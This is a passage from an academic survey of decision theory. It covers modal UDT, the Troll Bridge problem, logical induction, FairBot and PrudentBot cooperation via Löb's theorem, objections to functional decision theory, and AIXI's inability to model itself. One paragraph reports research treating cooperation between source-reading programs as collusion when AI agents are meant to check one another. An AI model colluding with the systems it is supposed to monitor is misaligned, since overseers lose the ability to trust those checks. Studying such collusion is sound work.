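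But the axiom depends on the problem. For any fixed version of modal UDT, one can construct an "evil" problem that is fair in this formal sense but that the version fails because it can't prove the payoff of each act. This limits what Yudkowsky and Soares can hope to show about fair problems, since an agent may lose because its reasoning is too weak, even if payoffs depend only on acts.

Modal UDT can even fail in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor fills box B only if it can prove in PA that the agent will take only that box. An agent that also uses PA finds no useful proof, so it takes its default action. If the default is to take both boxes, it gets $1,000.

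### Troll Bridge

Demski's Troll Bridge problem, which uses results by Sam Eisenstat, is harder to repair. An agent wants to cross a river. Crossing by the bridge is worth 10, and wading through the stream is worth 0. If the agent crosses the bridge for a dumb reason, a troll blows it up, and the agent gets −10. In the first version, the reason counts as dumb if PA is inconsistent.

The agent takes the act with the highest utility it can prove. It can prove that wading is worth 0. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10". Within PA, one can argue:

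1. Suppose that Q is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is worth at least 0.
3. So PA has proved that crossing is worth −10 and also that it is worth something else. Since the agent does cross, PA is inconsistent.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
5. So if Q is provable, then Q.
6. By Löb's theorem, Q.

The agent wades through the stream, although as far as anyone knows PA is consistent and the bridge was safe. Refusing to cross is defensible, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that PA is consistent. But the agent is oddly certain that the bridge would have exploded, as if stepping onto it could make arithmetic inconsistent. It resembles an evidential decision theorist who gives up smoking because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, except that here crossing would be a sign that the agent's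 own logic is inconsistent.

The agent still refuses to cross if it uses probabilities, even though these might seem to let it weigh a small risk of inconsistency against a good chance of gaining 10. Suppose it maximises expected utility, gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves, and plays chicken by crossing at once if its probability of crossing is zero. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing is worth −10. Then crossing looks worse than wading, so only the chicken rule could make the agent cross, and in that case the bridge explodes. By Löb's theorem again, the agent is certain that crossing is worth −10. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001, because it gives a safe crossing zero probability.

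The chicken rule protects proof-based agents from spurious proofs, but agents that use it fail at Troll Bridge.

The agent's reasoning may sound sane: "I would cross only if I had proved my own logic consistent, and I could prove that only if it were inconsistent." Demski replies by comparing the agent to a chess player. A player considering a move has to work out what would follow from it on the board. If she starts by assuming that she would have to be insane to play it, she may reject a good move only because she has already decided not to make it.

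### Learning what an act would do

Perhaps an agent shouldn't wait for proofs. Levine describes logical induction, a method for assigning something like probabilities to mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Each sentence is like a stock whose price changes daily as a slow process proves theorems. The defining condition is that no trader with bounded risk can make unlimited profits if it computes its trades in polynomial time (roughly, with feasible effort). An agent can use the prices as degrees of confidence about its own output, or about what another program will do.

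It can then use experience to estimate what an act would pay, provided that it sometimes tries the act. Demski and Garrabrant discuss agents that take a random act with some small probability. If such an agent faces the two bills many times, it will occasionally take the $10 and learn that this pays 10. This works only if the agent cannot predict when it is about to experiment. Otherwise it can treat the experiments as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

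Experiments can also mislead an agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine one applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would never steal. If the agent experiments by stealing at random, the interviewer may not predict or punish the theft, so the agent may conclude that stealing is profitable. But if it stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it. This is Newcomb's problem again, since the interviewer responds to what the agent's algorithm normally does.

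Troll Bridge remains a problem after the change if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an experiment. Demski states without proof that an agent using logical induction may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, before it notices the Löbian argument and stops. A simple learner that doesn't reason about proofs would keep crossing if it started out confident enough.

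*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers two easy ways to pass the test. One is to loosen the link between the agent's beliefs and its logic, so that it needn't become certain of everything it proves. The other is to use causal decision theory in a broad sense, evaluating acts with some notion of "what would happen if" other than conditioning. That notion could involve logical dependence as well as physical causes, as in FDT. This second approach requires an account of what would follow if a function returned a value that it does not return.

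Probabilities help more with a related problem about trust. Suppose an agent acts only on proofs and wants to build a successor that does the same. It wants to prove in advance that whatever its successor proves to be safe will be safe. By Löb's theorem, a proof system can't establish this about itself in general. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that this obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT, would keep their properties over time.

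### Cooperation by proof

The theorem that leads an agent to take the $5 can also lead two programs to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma when each can read the other's source code.

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects against a program that differs from it by a single space. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

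What happens when two FairBots meet? Each seems to be waiting for the other, so one might expect both searches to fail. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". Barasz and colleagues give this proof, the idea of which goes back to Slepnev:

1. From the code of the two programs, □A → B and □B → A.
2. So if A and B are both provable, then A and B are both true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
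3. If "A and B" is provable, then each of them is provable: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Putting these together, □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Both searches succeed, so both programs cooperate. The programs may be written in different languages, and may even use different proof systems if those systems have enough in common. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

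As in the choice between the two bills, a sentence becomes true if the programs can prove it, and Löb's theorem then supplies the proof. Whether the result is good depends on which sentence the programs are built to act on. FairBot gets cooperation because it is built to act on a proof of cooperation.

FairBot has one weakness. It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could defect and get more. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

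- in PA, that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- in PA+1, that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this stronger system to recognise programs like itself. For example, proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires showing that PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove that DefectBot cooperates, so the argument has to assume that PA is consistent. If PrudentBot used only PA for the second test, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

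| What the program does against: | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **PrudentBot** | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

These programs are fixed rules, so their success doesn't show that an agent following FDT would choose to act like them. Barasz and colleagues also found several obstacles to defining a best program of this kind. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a program closer to FDT's way of comparing options. The program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither could gain by submitting a different program.

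### Limits on proofs and on what programs can see

FairBot as described may have to search forever. Levine explains that Andrew Critch has used a bounded form of Löb's theorem to analyse a version that looks only at proofs up to a length *k*. Two copies cooperate if *k* is large enough, but it isn't known how large *k* must be. Levine lists this as an open problem, asking how long the shortest proof of the theorem's conclusion might be if its hypothesis has a proof of a given length. A good bound would help a programmer decide how long a search to allow. Some researchers prefer to avoid proofs and let each program simulate the other, with a small chance of acting without a simulation so that the process ends.

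In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) put the bounded theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also settled what happens when the bounded FairBot, which they call DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), meets CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection").

The argument relies on a symmetry between DupocBot and CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so it must reverse what each program does. When the two meet, the swap also exchanges the players, so they must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length in their proof system. By the same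 symmetry, two CupodBots with a high enough limit both defect, even though each would cooperate by default.

In all these cases, each program sees the other's full code, but Duclaux and colleagues also prove a result about programs that see less. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, the programs can achieve only what ordinary players could achieve in equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. In their experiments, programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other. Such cooperation is not always welcome, and the study treats it as collusion when AI agents are supposed to be checking one another.

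## Supposing that a function had a different output

An agent following FDT evaluates each option by supposing that her decision function returns it. But a function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If hers returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem, its returning "two boxes" is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling 3159. She therefore supposes something impossible when she evaluates any option other than the one her function returns.

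Philosophers call a conditional whose if-clause could not be true a counterpossible. The best-known account of conditionals, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, doesn't help with them. On that account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours where A happens. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the conditional counts as true whatever B is. "If my function returned 'two boxes', I would be rich" and "if my function returned 'two boxes', I would be poor" are then both true.

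Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Ideally, they would use an operator, true(φ), that takes any logical sentence φ and updates the agent's probabilities to describe a world where φ holds. FDT would then need no graph:

FDT*(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | true(F⟨P,x⟩ = a))

They don't know how to define this operator, so in the main formula they give the agent a graph that already shows what would change if the function had a different output.

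FDT's proponents regard the difficulty of supposing that a function had a different output as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. The comparison is imperfect because the mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent may be almost certain that her function returns "one box" and must still work out what would happen if it didn't.

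They also argue that causal theorists face a similar problem, since a deterministic agent can take only one act. But a causal theorist can suppose a slightly different past or different laws of nature without contradiction.

### Schwarz's three worries

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz first worries that every claim would follow from the supposition. When mathematicians prove something by contradiction, they suppose the opposite and accept whatever follows. Let A be the true claim that the agent's function returns "one box". If she supposes that A is false while keeping the mathematics that implies it, she has both A and not-A. From A, she can infer "either A is true or box B contains a round square". She also has not-A, so she can conclude that box B contains a round square. In the same way, she can show that the box is empty and that it contains a million. The agent that took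 the $5 bill instead of the $10 failed for a similar reason.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* tentatively suggests that if every false supposition about the agent's output implies a contradiction, she could find the hypotheticals in which she can prove that 0 = 1 and discard them. Only the act that FDT really recommends would remain. But FDT is supposed to recommend an act because its results are better than those of the alternatives. If the agent discards the alternatives before comparing results, nothing has made the remaining act right.

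Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would stay coherent. When the agent supposes that her function returns "two boxes", she presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms imply that it returns "one box", so she is certain of the axioms but not of something they imply, which violates the rules of probability. Expected utilities calculated from such probabilities might be meaningless.

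Kocurek answers by separating the agent's logic from that of the theorist who describes her. Suppose she imagines that "A and not-A" is true. In her own language, "A" and "not-A" both have probability 1, although their probabilities should add up to 1. The theorist can treat these as two sentences that she accepts, and use a separate symbol for his own "not". The claim that she both accepts and doesn't accept "A" still has probability zero. The theorist's probabilities then add up correctly, but this doesn't tell the agent how probable it is that the box is full.

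Schwarz's remaining worry is what else to hold fixed. The claim that FDT returns a certain output isn't about one event at one time, and he says we have no good models for supposing such general claims, even when they are possible. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists several ways to imagine that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336:

- Arithmetic is otherwise unchanged, so subtracting the same numbers from both sides gives 0 ≠ 0.
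- Addition has a single exception, for these two numbers. Then (6288 + 1047) + 1 is still 7336, but 6288 + (1047 + 1) is not.
- The plus sign stands for some other operation, such as subtraction.
- The numeral "1048" refers to a different number.
- Numerals to the right of the equals sign are in base 16.

MacAskill thinks the closest world where a sum has a different answer would have radically different laws of nature, because physics relies on mathematics. If the same is true of FDT's output, an agent who imagines taking two boxes should imagine a world without atoms, where the money in the boxes would hardly matter.

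Schwarz also asks whether changing the output for one problem changes the outputs for others. For example, an agent might have a choice between $1 and $5, with no predictor involved. If supposing that she takes the $5 meant supposing that she always takes as much as she can, including both boxes in Newcomb's problem, she might take the $1 instead.

The FDT formula avoids this by having a separate node for each input. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares also want outputs for different inputs to change together. In one of their examples, an agent values getting fit at $1,000,000 and each skipped gym session at $1,000. Getting fit takes a few dozen sessions, say 40. If she expects to skip the rest, going this week costs her $1,000 and achieves nothing. They say she should go anyway, because next week's decision is similar and she should expect to make it the same way. Going to all 40 sessions costs her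 $40,000 and gains her $1,000,000. But this week's input differs from next week's, if only in the date, so the formula as printed does not support this reasoning.

The version in which she chooses a whole policy does better. She compares complete sets of outputs, so she can plan to go to the gym every week and to take the $5 while leaving Newcomb's $1,000. This answers the worry about her own outputs, but she still has to know how other people's choices and forecasts would change with those outputs.

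### Considering other functions instead

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant, FDT′, that might let the agent avoid impossible suppositions by imagining that she used a different decision function. Her actual function, *d*, goes through a list of other functions, calculates how much utility she would get if she used each one, and copies the best. An agent can use a different function, so supposing that she does seems not to contradict mathematics.

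But the predictor has modelled *d*. If the agent imagines using another function while that model stays the same, the contents of box B stay the same too, and a function that takes both boxes looks best. To avoid this, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts *d* expects it to behave like the other function, which again means supposing that *d* has an output it doesn't have.

This argument assumes that the predictor would have modelled *d* whichever function the agent used. But if the agent had been using a different function all along, a predictor who examines people before filling the boxes would have modelled that one instead.

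### Two readings of "my decision algorithm"

Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here", which is true of some possible agents and false of others. Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, works out when this kind of supposition is enough.

The answer depends on what "my decision algorithm" refers to. The number of planets is eight, but "if the number of planets had been nine" describes a possible solar system, while "if eight had been nine" describes nothing possible. Philosophers call "eight" a rigid term because it refers to the same thing in every possible situation, while "the number of planets" is not rigid because it would refer to nine if there were nine planets.

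If "my decision algorithm" is a rigid term, it refers to the particular function the agent actually uses, and it is impossible to suppose that this function had a different output. If the term is non-rigid, it refers to whichever function she would be using in the imagined situation, so supposing that it returns "two boxes" just means supposing that she uses a function that does.

In Newcomb's problem, a person who isn't sure how she decides might be using a function that one-boxes or one that two-boxes. When she supposes that her algorithm returns "two boxes", she supposes that she has the second function. A predictor who had examined her would probably have noticed this and left box B empty. Her expected payoffs are the same as before, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and she doesn't have to suppose anything impossible to calculate them. Kocurek says that the non-rigid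 reading also leads her to smoke in the smoking lesion and to stay in Damascus.

The two readings come to the same thing only under a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Write δ for the function the agent actually uses, δ̂ for whichever function she would be using, and ‖ for "on the supposition that". The condition is:

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂ picks a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ picks a) = 1

In words, however she supposes that her algorithm picks act *a*, she remains certain that she is using the function she actually uses. Few people could satisfy this condition, since most can't observe their own decision process in that detail. Kocurek allows a few exceptions, such as someone who has learned her algorithm through years of therapy or brain scans, or a decision theorist who is sure she would follow a certain theory whatever it recommended. The condition better suits a program with access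 to its source code, and proponents of FDT had such programs in mind from the start.

Even a program that knows its own code can suppose that its programmers wrote something else, just as someone who knows that her coat is blue can ask what would have happened if it had been red. As Schwarz notes, Yudkowsky and Soares assume both that the agent is certain she follows FDT and that she holds this fixed in every hypothetical. Dropping the second assumption would make such a supposition possible again, but she may then no longer have a reason to cooperate with a twin.

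### A node for the decision rule

The causal graphs of MacDermott and colleagues, which give the agent's decision rule a node of its own, show why. Write R for the rule and U for her utility. Under FDT, the agent evaluates each possible rule *r* by

E[U | do(R = r)]

In Newcomb's problem, this intervention changes both her act and the forecast. It doesn't require anything impossible, because different agents have different rules.

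With twins, the result depends on what it means to intervene on the rule. Suppose both twins run rules compiled from the same source code. If the agent imagines only her own copy compiling differently, her twin's rule stays the same and she defects. If she imagines the code compiling differently everywhere, her twin's rule changes too and she cooperates. MacDermott and colleagues call the first kind of dependence physical and the second logical.

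They then sort decision theories by two criteria. The first is whether the agent conditions on her act or rule, intervenes on it physically, or intervenes on it logically. The second is whether she conditions on what she has seen ("updateful") or chooses a rule without doing so ("updateless").

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
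| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An updateless version of CDT agrees with FDT about both kinds of boxes without supposing anything impossible. Kocurek's non-rigid supposition leads to this version if we read it in the ordinary causal way. This version works for a predictor who has examined the agent, but not for a twin whose rule the agent's rule doesn't affect. Kocurek doesn't discuss the twins, so FDT's proponents still need logical dependence for the twin case, which Yudkowsky and Soares open with.

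Logical dependence is also hard to discover. In principle, an experimenter could learn what CDT requires by assigning acts at random to similar agents, as long as no predictor could foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, she could assign rules at random. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn what it needs to know. An experimenter could give pairs of twins new rules and observe that pairs who cooperate do better, but if she always gives both twins the same rule, she has already decided that they should change together.

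MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is an adequate substitute for FDT. An agent using updateless EDT conditions on having a certain rule, so she needs only correlations. MacDermott and colleagues think the two theories differ only in questionable problems such as the smoking lesion.

In the 2026 essay against FDT, Bentham's Bulldog considers this same move a defeat for FDT. If a predictor looks only for a gene that correlates with two-boxing, an agent who learned that her algorithm one-boxes would expect to lack the gene and to find a full box. She would then take one box, which FDT's proponents say she should not do. Counting only what she learns about other algorithms doesn't help, because an algorithm might check for the gene and fill the box accordingly.

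This is a difference from FDT, but it may not matter much. According to the tickle defence, an agent who already knows her inclinations may learn little about her genes from her choice. The substitute has a more serious limitation for programs. An agent that is certain of its own rule gives every other rule probability zero, so it can't condition on having one of them in the usual way.

### Accounts of impossible suppositions

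Agents who hold their own function fixed still need an account of counterpossibles. Kocurek describes three families of accounts in the philosophical literature.

One proposal adds impossible worlds to Stalnaker and Lewis's account. These worlds don't have to obey the laws of logic, so a function can return an output in one of them that it couldn't really return, without this making every other statement true. This answers Schwarz's first worry, but we still need to say which impossible worlds are closest to ours. A functional decision theorist wants the closest world where the agent two-boxes to have an empty box B and normal physics, while MacAskill thinks it would have no atoms.

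Another family of approaches adds nodes to causal models for facts that couldn't have been otherwise, such as the result of a sum. TDT and FDT use graphs of this kind. Such a graph gives exact answers, but they depend on where the person who drew it put the arrows.

In the third family, which includes work by Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak, we imagine our words meaning something else. Someone who says "if Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets" may be using "planet" in its older sense rather than imagining a bigger Pluto. Likewise, we could evaluate "if FDT returned 'two boxes'" by using "FDT" for a slightly different function. We already know how to reason with other people's definitions, which would help explain how anyone could know that a counterpossible is true.

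But changing what "FDT" means doesn't take any money out of box B. Kocurek therefore pairs each new interpretation with a possible world, and accepts that only some pairs are reasonable and that context determines which. For Newcomb's problem, we would want a world where both the agent and the predictor's model use the new function, but to choose that world we must already know that the agent and the model compute the same function.

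Kocurek doubts that one ordering of worlds or one graph would work for every case, and suggests that artificial agents might learn which ones bring them the most utility in typical situations. This way, an agent could learn how real predictors respond when its code changes. It would be harder to learn what would happen if the same code had a different output, since that never happens.

### Predictors who don't run the function

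Even with a complete theory of counterpossibles, an agent would need to know which things in the world depend on her function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes several implementations of the same function, but a predictor who is right 99% of the time is probably not running exactly that function. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether changing one's own algorithm would change a brother's, or whether changing one version of an AI model would change the next. He argues that without an answer, FDT gives no advice unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

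MacAskill's predictor who goes only by nationality is a clear case at the other extreme, and an FDT agent facing him takes both boxes. In another of MacAskill's examples, the predictor paints the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind. MacAskill counts this as another method that doesn't involve her algorithm. But the predictor is relying on a crude theory of how she responds to colours, and that response is at least part of her decision process. It is unclear whether the predictor would have made a different prediction if her function had a different output.

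MacAskill concludes that FDT is not yet a full theory. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* replies that, despite the gaps in FDT's definitions, people can build well-defined variants that do what it was meant to do. Modal UDT is one example, but it relies on proofs of what follows from its output, and an agent can rarely prove anything about a human predictor who is right 99% of the time.

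### From lesion to predictor by small steps

MacAskill also argues that FDT makes rational choice depend on tiny differences. Suppose a physical condition, like the lesion in the smoking case, makes people one-box and also causes money to appear in box B. An FDT agent takes both boxes, because the condition doesn't depend on her function. Now suppose that someone checks for the condition and puts the money in the box. MacAskill presumes that a functional theorist would now recommend one-boxing, since there is a predictor. He asks why it should matter that a person places the money, when that person might understand little or nothing of what he is doing.

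A functional decision theorist can deny that it matters whether a person makes the forecast, because the relevant question is whether the forecast would change with the agent's output. If the person only checks for the condition, he is like the predictor who looks at eye colour, and the agent should take both boxes in either case.

This reply doesn't cover MacAskill's second version, a series of cases in which the condition itself becomes more and more complicated until it is a full model of the agent's reasoning. Somewhere in the series, an FDT agent switches from taking two boxes to taking one, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference.

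Demski replies that every theory of expected utility has such switches. If one act is worth 1 and another 0.999, a small change can reverse their order. CDT also has switches that depend on causal structure. Suppose Newcomb's problem has its usual prizes, but a biased coin decides how box B gets filled. With probability *c*, someone fills it after seeing the agent take only that box. Otherwise, a predictor has already filled it or left it empty. Under CDT, one-boxing is better when *c* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, so the agent switches to one-boxing when *c* rises above 0.1%.

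An FDT agent can have the same kind of threshold. Let *k* be how much more likely box B is to be full if her function returns "one box" instead of "two boxes". One-boxing is better by *k* × $1,000,000 − $1,000. If *k* rises gradually from 0 to 0.98 over the series, this advantage rises from −$1,000 to $979,000, and she switches to one-boxing when *k* passes 0.001. Near that point, the two acts are worth almost the same, so the switch is harmless.

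This answer works only if dependence comes in degrees, or if the agent is uncertain whether it exists. If a process either implements her function or doesn't, *k* could jump from 0 to 0.98, and the value of her options would jump with it. In CDT's case, the coin has a known probability of producing each of two clear causal structures, whereas in MacAskill's series the structure may be unclear even to an agent who knows every physical detail.

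### The calculator with reversed signs

MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays every answer with the opposite sign from ours, so that 6288 + 1048 gives −7336. It might work out the sum and then reverse the sign, which would make its algorithm different from ours. Or people in that country might write positive numbers with a minus sign, in which case it runs the same algorithm. MacAskill thinks the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary. If so, it is also arbitrary whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm, and therefore whether an FDT agent should one-box.

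The example is a problem for a definition that requires two processes to run the *same* algorithm. It is less of a problem for a definition based on dependence, because if the sum had been different, both displays would have been different, whichever way we read the minus sign. A predictor whose simulation prints "two" whenever the agent would take one box can still fill the boxes correctly if she knows how to read its output. Dai's version of the theory already allows for this, since the AI looks for anything whose output is logically tied to its own.

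MacAskill's other example is harder to answer. On most accounts of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if its physical states correspond to the algorithm's steps under some translation, and there may be many translations. If part of the US economy happened to correspond to the agent's algorithm, then when she supposed that the algorithm had a different output, she would have to suppose that the economy was different too. The change in the economy might affect the value of her options far more than the boxes do.

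One could rule out such translations by requiring a translation to be useful. The rule "reverse the sign" is short and works for every sum, so anyone who knows it can get answers from the foreign calculator. To match the economy to FDT, someone would probably have to run FDT first and then write a long dictionary, which would be no help with the next problem. This requirement excludes the silliest cases but doesn't set a precise limit on how complicated a translation can be.

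Demski agrees that a good account should not imply that ordinary objects run countless algorithms at once, and adds that we need facts about computation anyway if we think an organism's suffering depends on which computations occur in it. Someone who rejects that view of the mind can ignore the question of which computations an object runs, and CDT doesn't require an answer to it.

### Two methods that always agree

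Bentham's Bulldog has a further argument that doesn't depend on how we define an algorithm. A gene correlates 99.9% with two-boxing. One predictor checks for the gene, and another simulates the agent with 99.9% accuracy. The simulation goes wrong in exactly the cases where the gene does, so the two methods always give the same prediction. Box one contains $3,000 if the prediction is "one box" and nothing otherwise, and box two contains $1,000. The argument is:

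1. If two methods of prediction always agree, it makes no difference to what an agent should do which of them the predictor uses.
2. The gene test and the simulation always agree.
3. Under FDT, the agent takes two boxes if the predictor uses the gene test and one box if he uses the simulation.
4. So FDT gives the wrong answer in at least one case.

To support the first premise, Bentham's Bulldog imagines that both methods send a signal, and the first signal to arrive determines the amount of money. Since the signals are the same, it shouldn't matter which arrives first.

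In this argument, "always agree" could mean two things. It could mean that the methods would agree whatever the agent's function returned. The function's output doesn't affect her genes, so on this reading it can't affect the simulation's result either. An FDT agent then takes both boxes in both cases, and the third premise is false. Or it could mean that the methods agree about everyone who actually plays, but would have disagreed if her function had returned something else. In that case an FDT agent treats the two cases differently, and a functional theorist will reject the first premise.

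A causal theorist also has reason to reject the principle. Suppose one person would fill box one after watching what the agent takes, misreading her choice 0.1% of the time. Another would fill it beforehand, using a forecast that always matches the first person's report, mistakes included. Under CDT, the agent takes only box one if the first person fills it, because one-boxing causes an expected gain of $2,997 and two-boxing only $1,003. If the second person fills it, she takes both boxes. The reason for the principle, that the money is the same either way, applies equally to reports and predictions, even if one insists that the principle covers only predictions. The principle fits EDT, in which only the correlations matter, but it can't easily support CDT against FDT.

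Bentham's Bulldog also describes a paradox. Someone has been psychologically identical to me until now, and defects against me in a prisoner's dilemma. If I hold their defection fixed, I should defect. But if we both defect, we are running the same algorithm, so I should cooperate. If I cooperate, we aren't running the same algorithm, so I should defect. A functional theorist can reject the first step. If we run the same function on the same input, I can't hold the other person's defection fixed while I consider cooperating. If we don't, I should defect. Matching final acts don't show that we run the same function, since two different functions can return the same act.

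### What a measure of similarity would have to deliver

FDT's proponents therefore need a way to measure how far one program's output depends on another's. Bentham's Bulldog points out that the measure can't count irrelevant resemblances, such as whether two people make similar jokes. It also can't be just the correlation between their decisions, or FDT would treat the smoking lesion as EDT does. The calculator example shows that the measure should ignore differences in notation without allowing arbitrary translations, and MacAskill's series of cases shows why it should come in degrees. An agent would also need to be able to estimate the dependence before she knows what she will do.

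One approach treats similarity between two programs as a matter of degree, measuring how much they have in common by comparing the length of a joint description with the lengths of separate ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) models an agent's policy and its environment as templates that can take smaller programs as components. It proves that, under certain conditions, policies and environments that share these smaller programs can be functionally similar to an arbitrarily high degree.

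But two programs can share code without depending on the same decision. They might use the same large arithmetic library to make unrelated choices. Another program might run the agent's entire code and then do the opposite. In a prisoner's dilemma against that program, an FDT agent should expect it to cooperate if she defects and to defect if she cooperates, so she should defect. She could not work this out from a high similarity score, because she needs to know how the other program's choice would change with hers.

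## AIXI and why it cannot be part of the world it predicts

An agent needs a model of the world that includes itself in order to work out how another program's choice would change with its own. AIXI, the best-known formal ideal of a learning agent, has no such model. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as a theory of how an agent with unlimited computing power should act in a world it knows nothing about.

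### How AIXI chooses

At each step, AIXI sends an action *a* to its environment and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward *r*. It aims for the largest total reward by the end of its lifetime, at step *m*. It doesn't know what its environment is, so it considers every program that could be producing its percepts. At step *k* it takes the action

aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{eₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

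The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- *q* is a program, and U is a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The last sum covers the programs that produce the percepts e₁…eₘ when given the actions a₁…aₘ as input.
- ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The weight 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the chance of writing the program by tossing a coin for each bit, so a program that is ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight.
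- The square brackets hold the rewards from now until the end of AIXI's lifetime.
- The alternating sums and maximums are the planning. AIXI averages over the percepts that might follow each action, and assumes that at every later step it will take the best action given what it has seen by then.

AIXI learns because programs that would not have produced its past percepts drop out of the last sum. The remaining programs keep their relative weights.

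Suppose only two programs still fit AIXI's observations. In both, lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B always gives 0 in the shorter program and 1 in the other, which is one bit longer. The shorter program has twice the weight, so B has a one in three chance of giving 1. With one step left, AIXI pulls A. With ten steps left, it tries B first, since it can switch to A if B gives 0. This plan has an expected total reward of 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 4.5 ≈ 6.33, compared with 5 for pulling A every time.

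AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction, which has a strong guarantee of accuracy. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that if a computable process generates the data and a predictor that knew the process would make *E* errors, the number of extra errors Solomonoff induction makes grows no faster than √*E*.

The guarantees for AIXI's actions are weaker than those for its predictions. A program's length depends on which universal machine runs it. For prediction, the choice of machine changes the error bounds only by a constant. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a bad choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. They also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Pareto optimality therefore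 doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

### No environment in its prior contains its equal

AIXI's prior contains only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI itself is not computable, or even limit computable, which means that no program can make successive guesses that always eventually settle on AIXI's action. Leike and Hutter trace this to the difficulty of detecting exact ties between actions and to the usual definition of value for an unlimited lifetime, which assumes that the agent survives forever. A version that accepts actions within a small margin of the best, and defines value differently, is limit computable. But even that version is too hard to compute to appear in AIXI's prior, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes.

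If AIXI plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against another AIXI, it has no correct hypothesis about its opponent. Its prior lacks a grain of truth, meaning it gives zero weight to the process that generates its percepts. The theorem that a Bayesian learner's predictions converge to the truth therefore doesn't apply.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI's predictions are still never much worse overall than those of any computable predictor. If a predictor has weight 2^(−100) in AIXI's prior, AIXI's total logarithmic loss exceeds that predictor's by at most 100 bits, however long the game lasts. But AIXI's probabilities are no longer guaranteed to settle down or be well calibrated. The existing proofs that its actions are good also assume that the true environment is in the prior.

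Adding the missing opponent to the prior doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two players each have a list of possible opponents and work out the best response to it. If the first player's response isn't on the second player's list, we can add it. But that changes the second player's beliefs, and may change its best response to one that isn't on the first player's list. We would need lists that already contain the best responses to themselves.

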